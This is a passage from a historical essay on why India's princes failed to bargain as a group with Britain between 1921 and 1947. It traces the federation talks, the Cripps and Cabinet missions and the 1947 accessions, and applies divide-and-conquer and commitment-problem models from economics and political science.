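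According to Creagh Coen, others thought Parliament should have amended the Act so that a handful of rulers could start the federation. This would have ended the princes' power to prevent it. But most Conservatives had accepted Indian ministers at the centre only because a large bloc of princes would sit beside them, so they were unlikely to vote for an amendment that allowed the ministers without the bloc.

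### Whether it would have lasted

R. J. Moore, in *The Crisis of Indian Unity* (1974), thought the argument about delay missed the point. In Ashton's summary, Moore considered the constitution unworkable because it did not meet the minimum demands of either Congress or the Muslim League. Ashton replies that a party can work a constitution it dislikes. Congress had condemned the whole Act and then taken office in the provinces. He quotes a study by B. R. Tomlinson, which described Congress's attitude to federation as "rejection in theory and a readiness to come to terms in practice".

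Congress would probably have accepted federation on some terms, though the conversations that Glendevon records from 1937 and 1938 contain evidence both for and against this. Jawaharlal Nehru told Lord Lothian, the former minister, that he would do everything possible to prevent federation. He said that defence would take most of the central revenue and leave ministers too little for the reforms that Congress had promised. Bhulabhai Desai, another Congress leader, was less hostile, but he wanted British India to federate first and the states to join when they were more developed politically. The industrialist G. D. Birla, who was close to Gandhi, believed that Congress was moving towards acceptance and that Gandhi cared mostly about how the states chose their members. Gandhi himself told Linlithgow in April 1938 that he wanted to break the Act, then insisted on the principle that the states'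 members be elected.

The League could not accept Congress's demand that the states' people elect their representatives, because Muslim politicians had counted on the princes' nominees to balance the Congress vote. The Aga Khan, quoted by Moore, said in 1940 that "the sugar had all come off" the federal pill once these members were to be elected. The princes did not want elections either. Any change large enough to satisfy Congress would therefore have alienated the League and frightened off rulers whose consent the federation needed. This difficulty was more serious than the dissatisfaction of two parties, because no British government could have removed it by improving the offer.

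An earlier start would have helped somewhat. Muslim politicians were weak and divided until 1937, and that year Jinnah was still willing to discuss a federation of British India that the states could join later if they held elections. But in the last months of 1937 the premiers of the Punjab and Bengal, the two largest provinces with Muslim majorities, backed the League, and the League condemned the federal scheme. Creagh Coen attributes the change to the shock of living under Congress ministries. By April 1938, when Linlithgow had hoped to inaugurate the federation, Jinnah was refusing any scheme that produced a Hindu majority, so Linlithgow would have faced the League's opposition even if he had kept to his timetable.

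Early that year Birla suggested to Linlithgow that the Muslims might as well have a federation of their own in the north-west. Glendevon says that Linlithgow at first thought Birla was teasing him.

Creagh Coen concludes that federation "could never have come off". He acknowledged having supported the partition of India, so he had no reason to regret federation's failure, but he also quotes Wylie's view that the anomalies might "have maybe ironed themselves out" if the government had got the constitution going. Wylie's guess has some merit, since the Act, with amendments, served as the constitution of India until 1950 and of Pakistan until 1956, and Creagh Coen thought it worked very well in Pakistan. By then, though, British officials no longer held reserved powers over Indian ministers, and the League had a country of its own. The Act's later history is therefore poor evidence that the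 political bargain of 1935 would have worked, even though it is good evidence that the Act's machinery could.

Federalism was also an Indian idea, though many accounts have treated it only as a British device for holding on to India. Beni Prasad, a political scientist at Allahabad, argued between the wars that India's ancient empires had allowed local autonomy and that a federation would suit the country's history. The poet and politician Muhammad Iqbal wanted one in which the provinces kept every power they had not expressly given up. Some historians now take such plans seriously as alternatives to a centralised nation-state, and they are right that many people hoped for a federal India. But its supporters wanted very different federations. Iqbal and most of the princes wanted a weak centre, while Sapru and the Hindu Liberals wanted a strong one, and few of them would have chosen the version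 in the Act.

Some people doubted that version at the time, as Copland's phrase implies. In January 1932 Lord Lothian, then a junior minister at the India Office, wrote to the South African statesman Jan Smuts that he saw no prospect of solving the Indian problem with "a gigantic parliamentary federation". He carried on because he saw no alternative. Sir Malcolm Hailey, who had advised the government at the first London conference, remembered people having doubts as soon as it ended.

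Copland's critics think he overrates the princes more generally. Narendra Singh called them a "side-show" to the struggles over independence and partition, except for a brief period in the 1930s. The federation was under discussion then, so the two men are not far apart on this subject. Margrit Pernau-Reifeld makes a more damaging criticism in her review of *The Princes of India in the Endgame of Empire, 1917-1947*. She thinks Copland, like the political officers he studied, underestimates the growing power of Congress. In her view, it was clear even without hindsight that autocratic states had poor prospects inside a democratic and perhaps socialist republic. Her point applies equally to a federation in which Congress would have been the largest party.

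She also questions his claim that the states had the military and economic strength to hold their own if they had stood together. The one state army that faced India's, in Hyderabad in 1948, lost quickly. Hyderabad fought alone, so its defeat does not show what the states could have done together. But in 1932 the rulers could not agree on the size of an upper house, and a joint defence would have required much more cooperation.

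## What happened to the Chamber between 1939 and 1947?

After the federation was suspended, the princes tried to protect themselves under whatever constitution would replace it. On 25 January 1940 the Standing Committee asked the Viceroy, Linlithgow, not to make any commitment affecting the states without their consent. Menon reports that Linlithgow promised to honour Britain's treaty obligations in full, although Zetland had privately admitted six months earlier that he shared the princes' doubts.

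On 12 March the full Chamber passed a resolution welcoming Dominion status for India, on condition that any future constitution guarantee the states' sovereignty, autonomy and treaty rights, and prevent any one unit from dominating the others. The princes also wanted a voice in the negotiations "proportionate to their importance and historical position". They did not say how to measure importance, which they had failed to agree on when they tried to divide the federal seats in 1932.

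### The Cripps mission

In March 1942, after Japan had taken Singapore and Rangoon, the British government sent Sir Stafford Cripps to India with a plan for self-government after the war. A constitution-making body would design a new Indian union, and any province that disliked the result could stay out and write its own constitution. The states could also join or stay out, but they might have to revise their treaties either way. The states would appoint members to the constitution-making body in proportion to their population, without the extra weight that the 1935 Act had given them in the federal legislature.

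The princes had apparently fallen out before Cripps arrived. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Indian Prince's Action* (1942) relayed a report that Bhopal had resigned from the Chamber, probably over how to present the princes' case. The report rested only on what a newspaper correspondent in Bombay took to be the general belief, but Bhopal was not among the rulers who met Cripps on 2 April. Nawanagar, then Chancellor, came with Bikaner and Patiala, and the Nawab of Chhatari represented the Nizam of Hyderabad.

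They asked Cripps whether states that stayed out could form a union of their own. He saw no fundamental difficulty but could not commit the government. They also asked whether Britain would still protect such states, and he said it would, by force as a last resort. Four days earlier he had told reporters that imperial troops would stay in India only at the request, or with the agreement, of one of the new Indian unions. A ruler who refused to join a union would therefore have relied on troops who might need that union's agreement to stay in India.

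On 10 April the states' delegation offered to help frame a constitution, provided that states which stayed out could form a union "with full sovereign status". The rulers already knew that Congress and the Muslim League were about to reject the plan, which both did that day. The chief minister of one large state wrote to the Political Department that the press was calling the failure a tragedy, but he felt "we escaped one very narrowly".

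In a letter reproduced in Kashmiri Overseas Association's *Documents 76 through 100*, Nawanagar, the Chancellor, described a feeling of "profound disappointment" in the states over what had come out of the mission. In June he asked for a clear statement that Britain stood by its treaties. The Political Department did not answer until January 1943. It said that Britain would still fulfil its fundamental obligations, but that usage had long affected the literal meaning of the treaties, and it discouraged the idea of a union of states. Linlithgow had privately told Leo Amery, the Secretary of State, that such a union was not practical politics. He was following the advice of Menon, by then his Reforms Commissioner, and of Menon's predecessor.

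Amery meanwhile wanted to replace the rulers of the smallest states with a single administration under the Viceroy, beginning in Orissa. He thought these states could not afford the standard of government their people would come to expect, and that their officials could not administer federal law. Linlithgow did not want to alarm the whole princely order during the war, so he instead attached small estates in Kathiawar and Gujarat to larger neighbouring states under the Attachment Scheme of 1943. The scheme covered about 7,000 square miles and 800,000 people. It probably added to the smaller rulers' distrust of the larger ones. In 1946 the Maharaja of Dungarpur, speaking for the smaller states, said they feared the larger states were trying to absorb them.

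### The resignation of 1944

Bhopal returned to the Chamber and became its Chancellor in 1944. He wanted the princes to act as a "Third Force" in Indian politics. In a weak central government where Congress and the League opposed each other, the states could hold the balance.

That September he gave notice of a resolution declaring that Britain could not transfer its relationship with the states to anyone else without their consent. On 26 November Lord Wavell, who had succeeded Linlithgow as Viceroy in 1943, disallowed the resolution as the Chamber's president. He objected to princes discussing such a delicate matter in public while they were discussing it with him.

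A week later the princes staged their most united protest since the Chamber's foundation. According to Hansard's *Indian States Chamber of Princes* (1944), the Chancellor, the Pro-Chancellor and nineteen members of the Standing Committee resigned on 3 December, just before the annual session. Amery told the House of Commons that the Viceroy could neither accept nor refuse the resignations, because the Chamber made these appointments itself. He also said that the government's latest reply to the princes, sent the day before, contained nothing new in principle. Papers Past's *Princes' Rights*, a press report of the time, suggests that the princes objected to this lack of change, since they had asked for a guarantee about their tie to the Crown and understood that Wavell had refused it.

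On 4 December the Maharaja of Gwalior chaired an informal meeting of eighty rulers in Delhi, which endorsed the protest. Later that month Bhopal said the princes had not published their reasons because they wanted to avoid unnecessary embarrassment. Hansard (1945) records that the Chamber had still not resumed its normal work when members of Parliament raised the matter again in March.

The protest had some effect. In June 1945 Wavell promised that Britain would not transfer its relationship with the states without their consent, as long as they did not withhold it unreasonably. The Standing Committee then withdrew its resignation. When the Chamber finally met in January 1946, Wavell went a little further. Dawn quotes him as saying that Britain did not intend to initiate "any change in this relationship or these rights without your consent". Bhopal announced that every state should have popular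 institutions with elected majorities, a policy that few of the Chamber's founders would have accepted.

### What the Cabinet Mission told the princes

In March 1946 Britain's new Labour government sent three ministers to India to arrange how Indians would write their own constitution. The Cabinet Mission, as it became known, consisted of Cripps, A. V. Alexander and Lord Pethick-Lawrence, the Secretary of State.

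Bhopal met them on 2 April. He said the states wanted to keep as much sovereignty as possible and would accept a loose federation, but not the one in the 1935 Act. If there were going to be two Indias, he saw no reason why the states should not form a third. He also asked Britain not to transfer paramountcy to an Indian government.

That afternoon Pethick-Lawrence told the Standing Committee's representatives that paramountcy would end when British India became independent. Britain would not keep troops in India to maintain internal order, so the Crown would be unable to meet its treaty obligations to the states, and the states would be released from theirs. The ministers did not plan to tell the politicians of British India this unless they had to, because they thought it might weaken the states in negotiations.

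The Mission set out the policy in a memorandum, which it gave to Bhopal on 12 May and to the press ten days later. All the rights that the states had surrendered to Britain would return to them. The states would then have to join a federation with the new government or governments of British India, or make "particular political arrangements" with them. Under the Mission's constitutional plan of 16 May, the states would give up only foreign affairs, defence and communications. They would have up to 93 seats in the Constituent Assembly, which would write the constitution.

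Sir Conrad Corfield, the head of the Political Department, told the princes in June that the end of paramountcy put them in the best possible bargaining position. He was right about the law, since no Indian government would inherit Britain's powers over them. But refusal was no longer safe, as it had been in 1939, when a ruler who rejected federation could remain under British protection. A ruler who refused now would face his own subjects without British troops, and he would depend on a much larger neighbour for railways, posts and trade. Several major states had strengthened their armies during the war, but most of the others had few means of putting down a rising.

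Bhopal understood the danger and asked Wavell to ensure that major questions affecting the states would need the support of a majority of their own representatives, and that the states could call for a review of the constitution every ten years. Wavell replied that the states would have to negotiate most of these points with British India. On 2 June Bhopal protested that Britain could not have meant to leave the states as "a sort of no man's child". Eight days later, however, the Standing Committee welcomed the declaration on paramountcy, which gave the princes what they had been requesting since the 1920s. Purushotham observes in *From Raj to Republic* that it also freed Indian nationalists from the treaty rights that had obstructed every earlier constitution. Menon made the same point in 1947, when he told the Congress leader Vallabhbhai Patel that they would be "writing on a clean slate".

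The princes had no agreed plan for using their new freedom. Dungarpur wanted all the states except Hyderabad, Kashmir and Mysore to form nine regional groups. The Raja of Bilaspur, whose state had little more than 100,000 people, wanted every state to regain its independence and said his would fight if necessary. Sir C. P. Ramaswami Aiyar, now chief minister of Travancore, thought small states that refused to form groups should be left to their fate.

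### The split of 1947

The Constituent Assembly first met in December 1946, without the Muslim League. On 29 January 1947 a conference of rulers in Bombay set out the states' conditions for taking part. The new union was not to interfere with their constitutions, boundaries or dynasties, and each state would see the finished constitution before deciding whether to join. Until then, a Negotiating Committee under Bhopal would speak for all of them.

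Two states acted independently of the Chamber. Cochin announced in July 1946 that it would send elected representatives to the Assembly. On 8 February 1947 Baroda's chief minister, Sir B. L. Mitter, said that his state was negotiating directly and that the Bombay resolution did not bind it.

Bhopal's committee met the Assembly's negotiators the same day. Bhopal wanted assurances on the January conditions before discussing anything else, while Jawaharlal Nehru and Patel wanted to discuss only how the states would take their seats. The next day the Maharaja of Patiala broke the deadlock by asking Nehru to clarify his position. Nehru said that Congress would not oppose monarchy in the states, change their boundaries without consent or force any state to join. By early March the two sides had agreed how the 93 seats would be distributed and that at least half of the states' members should be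 elected.

On 20 February Prime Minister Clement Attlee announced that Britain would leave by June 1948. Nehru therefore asked the states to join the Assembly in April. Bhopal insisted on consulting the rulers first, and his office circulated a paper that recommended waiting.

The Maharaja of Bikaner, whose father had worked with Bhopal for federation in the early 1930s, answered with a circular of his own. He argued that states scattered among the provinces needed a strong central government before the British left. If they stayed out of the Assembly, he said, they would seem to be helping the League and would set themselves against their own subjects. On 1 April he attended the Standing Committee only long enough to approve a letter to Nehru, then walked out.

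The conference that opened the next day tried to keep both groups together. It resolved that states could enter the Assembly once the Assembly had ratified the agreement between the two negotiating committees. Nehru thought he only had to report the agreement rather than have it ratified, so Bhopal advised the states to stay away. Bhopal also appealed to Patiala, the Pro-Chancellor, to follow the Chamber's decision whatever his own opinion. Patiala replied that his office placed no special obligation on him and that nobody had ever treated the Chamber's resolutions as binding, and the Chamber's founding rules supported him.

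On 18 April Nehru warned that the country would regard any state outside the Assembly as hostile. Liaquat Ali Khan of the Muslim League told the states to ignore the threat. Ten days later representatives of Baroda, Bikaner, Cochin, Jaipur, Jodhpur, Patiala and Rewa took their seats, and other states gradually followed.

Menon, who soon had the job of persuading the princes to join India, clearly admired Bikaner's circular, and his admiration makes Bhopal's position sound less reasonable than it was. A state that entered before settling its terms would lose some leverage, and Bhopal had only Nehru's word for the assurances. But his larger plan needed Congress and the League to share a weak central government, and by April that was becoming unlikely. Some Hindu rulers also suspected that Bhopal, a Muslim, was working for Pakistan.

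### The end of the Chamber

On 3 June the new Viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, announced that Britain would divide British India between India and Pakistan. He told the states' negotiators that neither country was likely to have the loose central government that the Cabinet Mission had planned. Bhopal resigned as Chancellor at once. He wrote that his state would become independent when paramountcy ended, wanted no further connection with the Chamber, and would negotiate for itself. He considered the Chamber *functus officio*, a legal term for a body that has finished its work.

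The Maharaja of Patiala took over as Chancellor, and the Standing Committee resolved that the Chamber would cease to exist when paramountcy lapsed. Some rulers wanted a new organisation to replace it. The states large enough to have their own seats in the Constituent Assembly drafted a constitution for one, but the smaller states distrusted them, and the rulers of the larger states took too long to settle their personal differences.

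In July Patel became head of a new States Department, with Menon as its secretary. Menon proposed that the states join India for defence, external affairs and communications only. He had suggested a similar scheme to Linlithgow in 1942, covering just defence and external affairs, but Linlithgow had done nothing with it. Patel doubted that they could persuade the rulers before independence on 15 August, but Menon thought the shortage of time might help. When Menon told Corfield about the plan, Corfield, who remembered the accession talks of the 1930s, "literally threw up his hands in surprise".

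On 25 July, Mountbatten told a special session of the Chamber that the princes could no more run away from the neighbouring Dominion than from their own subjects, and that they had to accede before 15 August. A committee of ten rulers and twelve ministers settled the text of a new Instrument of Accession in six days. The first rulers signed that weekend, according to Papers Past's *Fate of the Princes Is In the Balance*.

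The committee had some influence over the wording, but the government held most of the power. On 1 August the government announced that it would continue existing arrangements on matters such as posts and customs only with rulers who acceded. *A Federation of Equals?* (Svensson, 2016) finds a "dearth of credible negotiation partners" in the making of the Indian federation, and the Chamber was certainly not one by then. The Chamber ended with paramountcy on 15 August.

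On paper, the rulers accepted much lighter terms in 1947 than those they had refused in 1939, giving up three subjects instead of more than forty and taking on no financial obligations. But the two offers are hard to compare, because the 1939 offer was for a permanent place under a finished constitution, while the 1947 Instrument was a stopgap until the Assembly wrote one. Menon also valued the defence clause because it let the Indian government enter a state whose internal security was in danger. The light terms did not last, as the government soon began merging small states into Orissa and the Central Provinces. These mergers, Scroll.in notes, broke the promises of non-interference that Patel and Mountbatten had made in July.

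## Why did bargaining as a group fail?

The princes failed in two different ways. From 1921 to 1932 they asked Britain to limit paramountcy, which only Britain could do, but they usually had little to offer in return, and Britain refused. When Britain asked them to join a federation between 1935 and 1939, they could block the scheme by staying out, and they did, but they never obtained a union on terms they would accept.

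The princes' quarrels partly explain why their paramountcy campaign failed. In May 1927 Irwin was already complaining of their "temperamental incapacity to agree among themselves", in a letter that Ashton quotes. The federation talks need a different explanation, because the princes at Bombay rejected the federal offer unanimously in June 1939.

### How to buy off a group cheaply

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) gives a general economic model of how one strong party can exploit many weaker ones by dealing with them separately. The strong party, called the principal, makes offers to several agents, and each agent's welfare depends on what the others sign as well as on what he signs. The principal must give each agent at least as much as he would get by refusing. Her profit is therefore the total gain from the deal minus the sum of what the agents could get by refusing, so she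 benefits from making refusal less attractive. If one agent's signature hurts the others, she can use it to get them to sign for less.

In one of Segal's examples, a monopolist offers buyers contracts that forbid them to deal with a rival. The rival will enter the market only if enough buyers do not sign. A buyer who has not signed gains *b* if the rival enters, but each signature makes entry less likely. Each signature therefore harms the remaining buyers, and the monopolist does not have to compensate them.

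The same reasoning applies to rulers. Suppose that three of them will each gain 10 if they all hold out against Britain, and nothing if any one of them signs. Britain would have to pay 30 to compensate them as a group, but it could pay much less by making three separate, public offers.

| Ruler | The most he can get by holding out | Britain's offer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10, if the others also hold out | 11 |
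| Second | 0, once the first has signed | 1 |
| Third | 0, once the first has signed | 1 |
| Total | | 13 |

The first ruler signs regardless of what he expects the others to do, because 11 is the most he can get. The other two know this, so they no longer expect to get 10 each, and they accept 1 each rather than nothing. Nobody has behaved foolishly or broken a promise, but the three rulers have given up 30 for 13. If their success would have cost Britain 20, it would have left the two sides together 10 better off, but Britain still prefers paying 13 to losing 20.

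Britain can spend less if the rulers mistrust one another. If every ruler already expects one of the others to give in, an offer of 1 each is enough, and Britain spends only 3. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) studies this kind of problem through the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts his companions will settle for the hare. An outsider who would lose if the hunters cooperated can sabotage their communications, bribe some of them or punish those who cooperate. The paper includes imperialism among its applications.

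Large groups are especially easy to exploit. If the example had 108 rulers, as many as had their own seats in the Chamber, Britain would pay 118 instead of 1,080. Che and Spier (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, found a similar effect in lawsuits. A defendant who makes separate offers can settle with many plaintiffs for less than their claims are jointly worth, and the plaintiffs do worse as their number grows. Plaintiffs can defend themselves by paying one another. In the example, the second and third rulers could each promise the first ruler 1 for holding out. He would then get 12 by refusing, so Britain's offer of 11 would no longer be enough. But he would have to trust their promise, since the Chamber's decisions were not binding.

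Britain's saving also depends on treating the rulers differently. If it had to make them all the same offer, it would need to pay 11 each, or 33 in total, to be certain of success. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) finds that the effects of requiring equal offers depend on whether agents become more or less eager to sign as others do.

Whether such offers work also depends on whether they are secret. The second ruler accepts 1 because he knows what the first has received. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, show that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when everyone sees them, but fail when each agent sees only his own offer and a surprising offer does not change his beliefs about what the others have received.

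### How far the paramountcy campaign fits

Some of the record fits these models well. For a century, Britain had kept the states from communicating with one another, which is the kind of sabotage Posner and his co-authors describe. In the Berar dispute, the Nizam of Hyderabad pursued his own claim and provoked a statement from Lord Reading that weakened every other ruler's position. In the customs talks of 1927, Bhavnagar had less at stake than its neighbours because it had a separate agreement.

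Members of the Chamber also looked for private channels to the Viceroy. In November 1924 the ruler of Gwalior proposed a small advisory committee of princes, which Thompson, the Political Secretary, saw as an attempt to bypass the Chamber. In September 1929 the Nawab of Bhopal, who had recently joined the Standing Committee, asked Irwin to free the princes from intervention. He assured Irwin that "certain Rulers" could be fully trusted and would "stand by you through thick and thin". This was a poor way to bargain, because he was promising their support whatever Irwin answered.

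But the worked example depends on a reward for the ruler who breaks with the group, and there is little sign of one at the decisive moment. When Rewa and Hyderabad opposed a binding tribunal at Simla in September 1932, they were defending views they already held. The Maharaja of Rewa had told Irwin in February 1927, before the Viceroy's first informal talks with the princes, that the states would still need an unrestricted paramountcy to protect them from agitation. According to Ashton, the rulers of Udaipur, Jodhpur and Jaipur agreed with him. The Nizam got neither Berar nor his military guarantee in return for his help.

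These rulers thought they would lose if the Standing Committee won. In the example, suppose a united stand would leave two rulers better off by 10 each but the third worse off by 5. Britain can then break the front without paying anybody. An observer who sees only the result might suspect a bribe, even though the rulers just wanted different things.

Even the members of the Standing Committee had aims that were hard to reconcile. Ashton argues that they hoped for a Crown strong enough to protect them from British India but too weak to interfere in their states. There is a similar difficulty in their memorandum for the talks of May 1927, where they asked for legal protection in disputes with British India and a voice in its economic policy while trying to keep their political distance from it.

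A larger problem with applying the example to the 1920s is that the three rulers can gain 10 each by refusing to sign, whereas the real princes had almost nothing to refuse. Britain already exercised paramountcy and did not need their signatures to keep doing so. A perfectly united Chamber could have complained more effectively, but it could not have stopped the Political Department from following its usual practice.

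Two cases help separate the effect of unity from the effect of bargaining power. In January 1926 the Chamber voted unanimously for a share of the customs revenue. A committee of the Viceroy's council examined the claim, and every member except Thompson opposed it. In 1921 the Chamber had asked for protection from the press over Gwalior's objections, and it got a law the next year. Sir William Vincent, the Home Member of the Viceroy's council, had first thought the law unnecessary. He changed his mind partly because he feared that unprotected princes might "encourage sedition and intrigue" against the government in their states. The comparison is imperfect, because the press law also cost the government much less than a share of the customs would have, but it suggests that officials cared more about what the princes might do than about how many of them had voted for something.

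Lord Reading's conduct as Viceroy suggests that the government was more willing to confer when it faced a crisis. In December 1921, at the height of Gandhi's non-co-operation campaign, he was prepared to hold a round-table conference with Gandhi and the moderate nationalists, but Gandhi's conditions prevented it. By the summer of 1922 the campaign had collapsed and Gandhi was in prison. Despite Bikaner's loyalty, the government dismissed his request for a round-table conference with the princes as incompatible with the Viceroy's position.

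The princes gained real bargaining power only at the end of 1929, when Britain needed them for the London conference. But they could not deliver what Britain wanted. The Standing Committee could promise its own members' support, but a federation needed many other states, including some that had never accepted the Chamber's leadership.

Irwin had also seen that full concessions would leave the princes no reason to federate. Britain therefore wanted the princes to commit themselves first, while they wanted to see the concessions before committing. The Chamber might have arranged an exchange if it had been able to bind its members, but it had no such power, and by September 1932 some of the most important states openly opposed its terms.

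### Why the federation talks rewarded waiting

After 1935 Britain had little reason to divide the princes, because it needed many of them to join the federation and a quarrel could keep a ruler out. In a working paper described on the blog Duck of Minerva, Brenton Kenkel questions whether dividing a population helps a conqueror who wants tribute from it. The British record in the 1930s supports some scepticism, because in 1932 Davidson begged the princes not to look disunited, and in 1939 Linlithgow urged them to hold together.

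Britain's difficulty in these years was more like that of a bidder for a company, another of Segal's examples. Suppose the bidder would run the company better and needs a majority of the shares. A small shareholder knows his own decision will hardly affect the result. If the bid succeeds without him, he keeps a share in a more valuable company. He will therefore sell only for about what the share would be worth after the takeover, which leaves the bidder little profit. If everyone reasons this way, the bid can fail even though they would all have gained from it.

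Under the Act of 1935, most rulers had reason to wait before joining. The federation could not begin until states with 52 upper-house seats and half the states' total population had joined. A ruler who shared one seat with several neighbours had almost no influence on whether it reached those figures. He could still apply to join after it began, and in the meantime he could watch how the federal government treated the first members and ask for better terms.

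The analogy is imperfect. A shareholder who holds out benefits when the bid succeeds, whereas British officials expected a prince outside the federation to suffer because he would have no voice at the centre. But this danger would arise mainly if many other princes joined. While few had joined, a ruler had little to fear from staying out, and every ruler who waited gave the others a reason to wait.

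Segal shows that a principal could in theory overcome this by offering everyone good terms and threatening anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available, so that each agent's own answer decides what happens to him. British ministers had ruled out such threats by promising their own critics that they would not put pressure on the princes.

A scheme that required every ruler to join would also have made each ruler's choice decisive, but Segal explains why such schemes are fragile in large groups. If 100 rulers all wanted to accept, but each had a 2 per cent chance of failing to reply by accident, at least one reply would be missing about 87 per cent of the time. Parliament sensibly allowed the federation to start once rulers representing half the states' seats and population had joined. This made it less vulnerable to one obstinate ruler, but also made most rulers' answers matter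 less.

Britain also gave up most of its freedom to offer different states different terms. Linlithgow's parliamentary committee had wanted the Instruments of Accession to be as alike as possible, and Zetland repeatedly objected that if one state received a favour, all the others would demand it. In the worked example, a rule of equal treatment raises the price from 13 to 33. The rule had a comparable effect here, since a concession Britain could accept for Mysore or Kashmir could mean giving up a great deal if extended to every state.

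Linlithgow came closest to the cheaper method in July 1939, when he proposed to protect the customs rights of a few coastal states and hoped that the rest would follow. Chan analyses such offers in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, where the principal ranks the agents and wins them over in order, each acceptance making the next easier to get. The principal needs to be confident that later agents will respond to earlier acceptances. Linlithgow could not give Zetland that assurance, and Zetland turned the plan down.

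Bargaining as a group may have made the princes' demands tougher. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group*, a CESifo working paper, models a group whose members disagree about what they would accept and are unsure how firm the other side is. Every member supports a more aggressive proposal than he would make alone, because the other side's response will show how far it can be pushed and so reduce the disagreement within the group. The resolution of April 1932, in which Bikaner and Bhopal backed a wider demand than their own, somewhat resembles this, though Ashton's simpler explanation is that they were placating their colleagues.

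The princes could also reasonably doubt that an offer was final. In January 1939 Linlithgow told them not to expect any substantial improvement, but six months later he was asking Zetland for one. The rulers who held out were largely right about Linlithgow's willingness to improve the terms, but they misjudged Zetland's.

### Promises that might not last

If both sides could have gained from a federation, why did they not find terms that suited them both? The political scientist James Fearon asked a similar question about war. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he argues that because fighting is costly and risky, there will usually be some settlement that both states would prefer. Rational leaders may still miss it, he argues, mainly because they have private information about their strength or determination and an incentive to exaggerate them, or because they cannot trust each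 other to keep the agreement later.

In the federation talks, a ruler knew better than the Viceroy which of his demands he would drop. The emissaries of 1936 also gave him reason to exaggerate, because they recorded his demands without asking him to commit himself. Officials could not reliably tell whether Bikaner's 116 limitations were what he needed, an opening bid, or a way of making the scheme look absurd.

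The second problem, which political scientists call a commitment problem, was harder to solve. A promise is worth little if whoever makes it may later lack the power or the will to keep it. The princes relied on British officials to protect them from Indian ministers, but federation would have moved power from those officials to the ministers. Even if Britain made its promises sincerely in 1939, it might be unable to keep them in 1949.

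Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a state keeps 12 lakh of customs revenue a year if it stays outside the federation. If it joins, it will receive 14 lakh if Britain's promises hold and 4 lakh if they fail. A ruler who cares only about the average result should join if he thinks the promises have a better than 80 per cent chance of holding. An extra lakh from the Viceroy lowers that threshold only to 70 per cent, so even a generous financial offer cannot make up for serious doubt about the future. A court that reliably enforced the promises would help him more than a large payment.

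The Nizam saw this problem before the Act existed, and in August 1931 he asked for a written assurance that the Crown would keep the "moral and material means" of protecting Hyderabad. Other rulers reached a similar position after seeing how little provincial governors did in 1938 to protect the states from agitators. Zetland's private admission that the government shared their doubts is unusually good evidence, because he had every reason to believe the opposite. An Instrument of Accession was also permanent, so a ruler could not leave if the promises failed.

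The calculation above assumes that the state is safe outside the federation. If the ruler doubts that too, and values staying out at only 9 lakh, he should join with any chance better than 50 per cent. The princes closely examined what Britain promised them inside a federation. They seem to have been less suspicious of its promise to protect them if they stayed out, though that promise depended on the same government and, in the end, the same troops.

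### Ranking the causes

The causes below are listed roughly from best to least supported. The ratings show how much each cause contributed to the failure, as far as the evidence allows a judgement.

| Cause | Paramountcy campaign, 1921–32 | Federation talks, 1935–39 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on British protection | Strong | Strong |
| Doubt that promises would last | Moderate | Strong |
| Different interests, from unequal size and location | Strong | Moderate |
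| Rulers' lack of consent from their subjects | Moderate | Moderate |
| Waiting under the threshold rule | Did not apply | Moderate |
| Separate treaties | Weak | Moderate |
| Personal rivalry | Moderate | Weak |
| Weak staff | Weak | Weak |
| British payments to break up the group | Weak | Weak |

The princes' dependence on the British affected everything else. A ruler could hardly threaten to withdraw his cooperation from the government that kept him on his throne. The Maharaja of Kashmir joined the attack on paramountcy at the Chamber in February 1930. In the summer of 1931 his Muslim subjects rioted, and the Government of India had to send troops. He then set up a council, and a commission headed by a British official to inquire into the Muslims' grievances. Only a few years earlier Watson, a senior official in the Political Department, had called it "unthinkable for many years to come"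 that Britain would have to press reforms on a tolerably just ruler because his subjects demanded them.

This dependence also explains why rulers who resented British power were so anxious about losing it. It made the reliability of British promises the central question in the federation talks. Rulers able to defend themselves would have cared less about who the Governor-General's ministers were.

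That dependence arose partly because the rulers lacked their subjects' consent, which also weakened their arguments. In September 1926 a committee of the Viceroy's council considered the princes' request that the Viceroy deal with the states without consulting the council. Sir Alexander Muddiman, by then the Home Member, objected that his colleagues were thinking only of the princes, and wondered whether the princes' subjects would welcome the change. The committee accepted the principle but postponed the change until British India had responsible government. Muddiman had also warned that the Legislative Assembly would never agree, so concern for the subjects was not the only reason for the delay.

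An elected government in a state would have been harder to dismiss in this way, but it might not have made federation easier, since elected ministers might have had their own objections. Mysore and Travancore had representative assemblies with limited powers and still faced agitation in 1937 and 1938. No ruler tested elected government on a large scale before the war, so the table lists this cause as only moderate.

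Differences in size between the states hurt group bargaining most in the Chamber's early years, when they kept most of the greatest states away. But location was at least as important as size. Rewa was not one of the greatest states, but its ruler sided with Hyderabad because he feared the politicians across his border. Size mattered less after 1935. Parliament had by then settled the distribution of seats, which the princes had been unable to agree on, but they still refused to join the federation.

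The separate treaties gave some rulers particular privileges to defend, such as the customs rights of the coastal states, and made it hard to write one set of terms for everybody. Yet in 1947 rulers with very different treaties, or none, signed a standard Instrument of Accession within weeks, because refusing now had worse consequences. The treaties therefore cannot have been the main obstacle in 1939.

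Contemporaries enjoyed describing personal rivalry more than any other cause. It split the Standing Committee in 1931, when Patiala lost the chancellorship and turned against federation. Ambition may also have played a part among federation's supporters. A British official reported that year that Bikaner hoped to become defence minister in the federation and, eventually, Viceroy. This was gossip, but if true it would help explain why Bikaner was more attached to the scheme than most of his colleagues.

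But the rivals could cooperate when they wanted to. Bikaner and Patiala made peace in March 1932, and the campaign for a binding tribunal still failed six months later, because of Rewa and Hyderabad. By 1935 Bikaner, Patiala and Bhopal were taking the same objections to the Viceroy together. Without the rivalry, the princes might have presented a better case in London in 1931 and 1932, but that probably would not have persuaded the Nizam to accept limits on paramountcy or federal officials in Hyderabad.

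Poor organisation was the least important reason for the failure. The Standing Committee had no case ready for Butler's inquiry in January 1928, but by the autumn it had hired expensive English lawyers. It still lost, on a question that Birkenhead had settled before the inquiry began. In the federation talks, the princes' lawyers were good enough to find real weaknesses in the Act.

### The case that the princes were right to refuse

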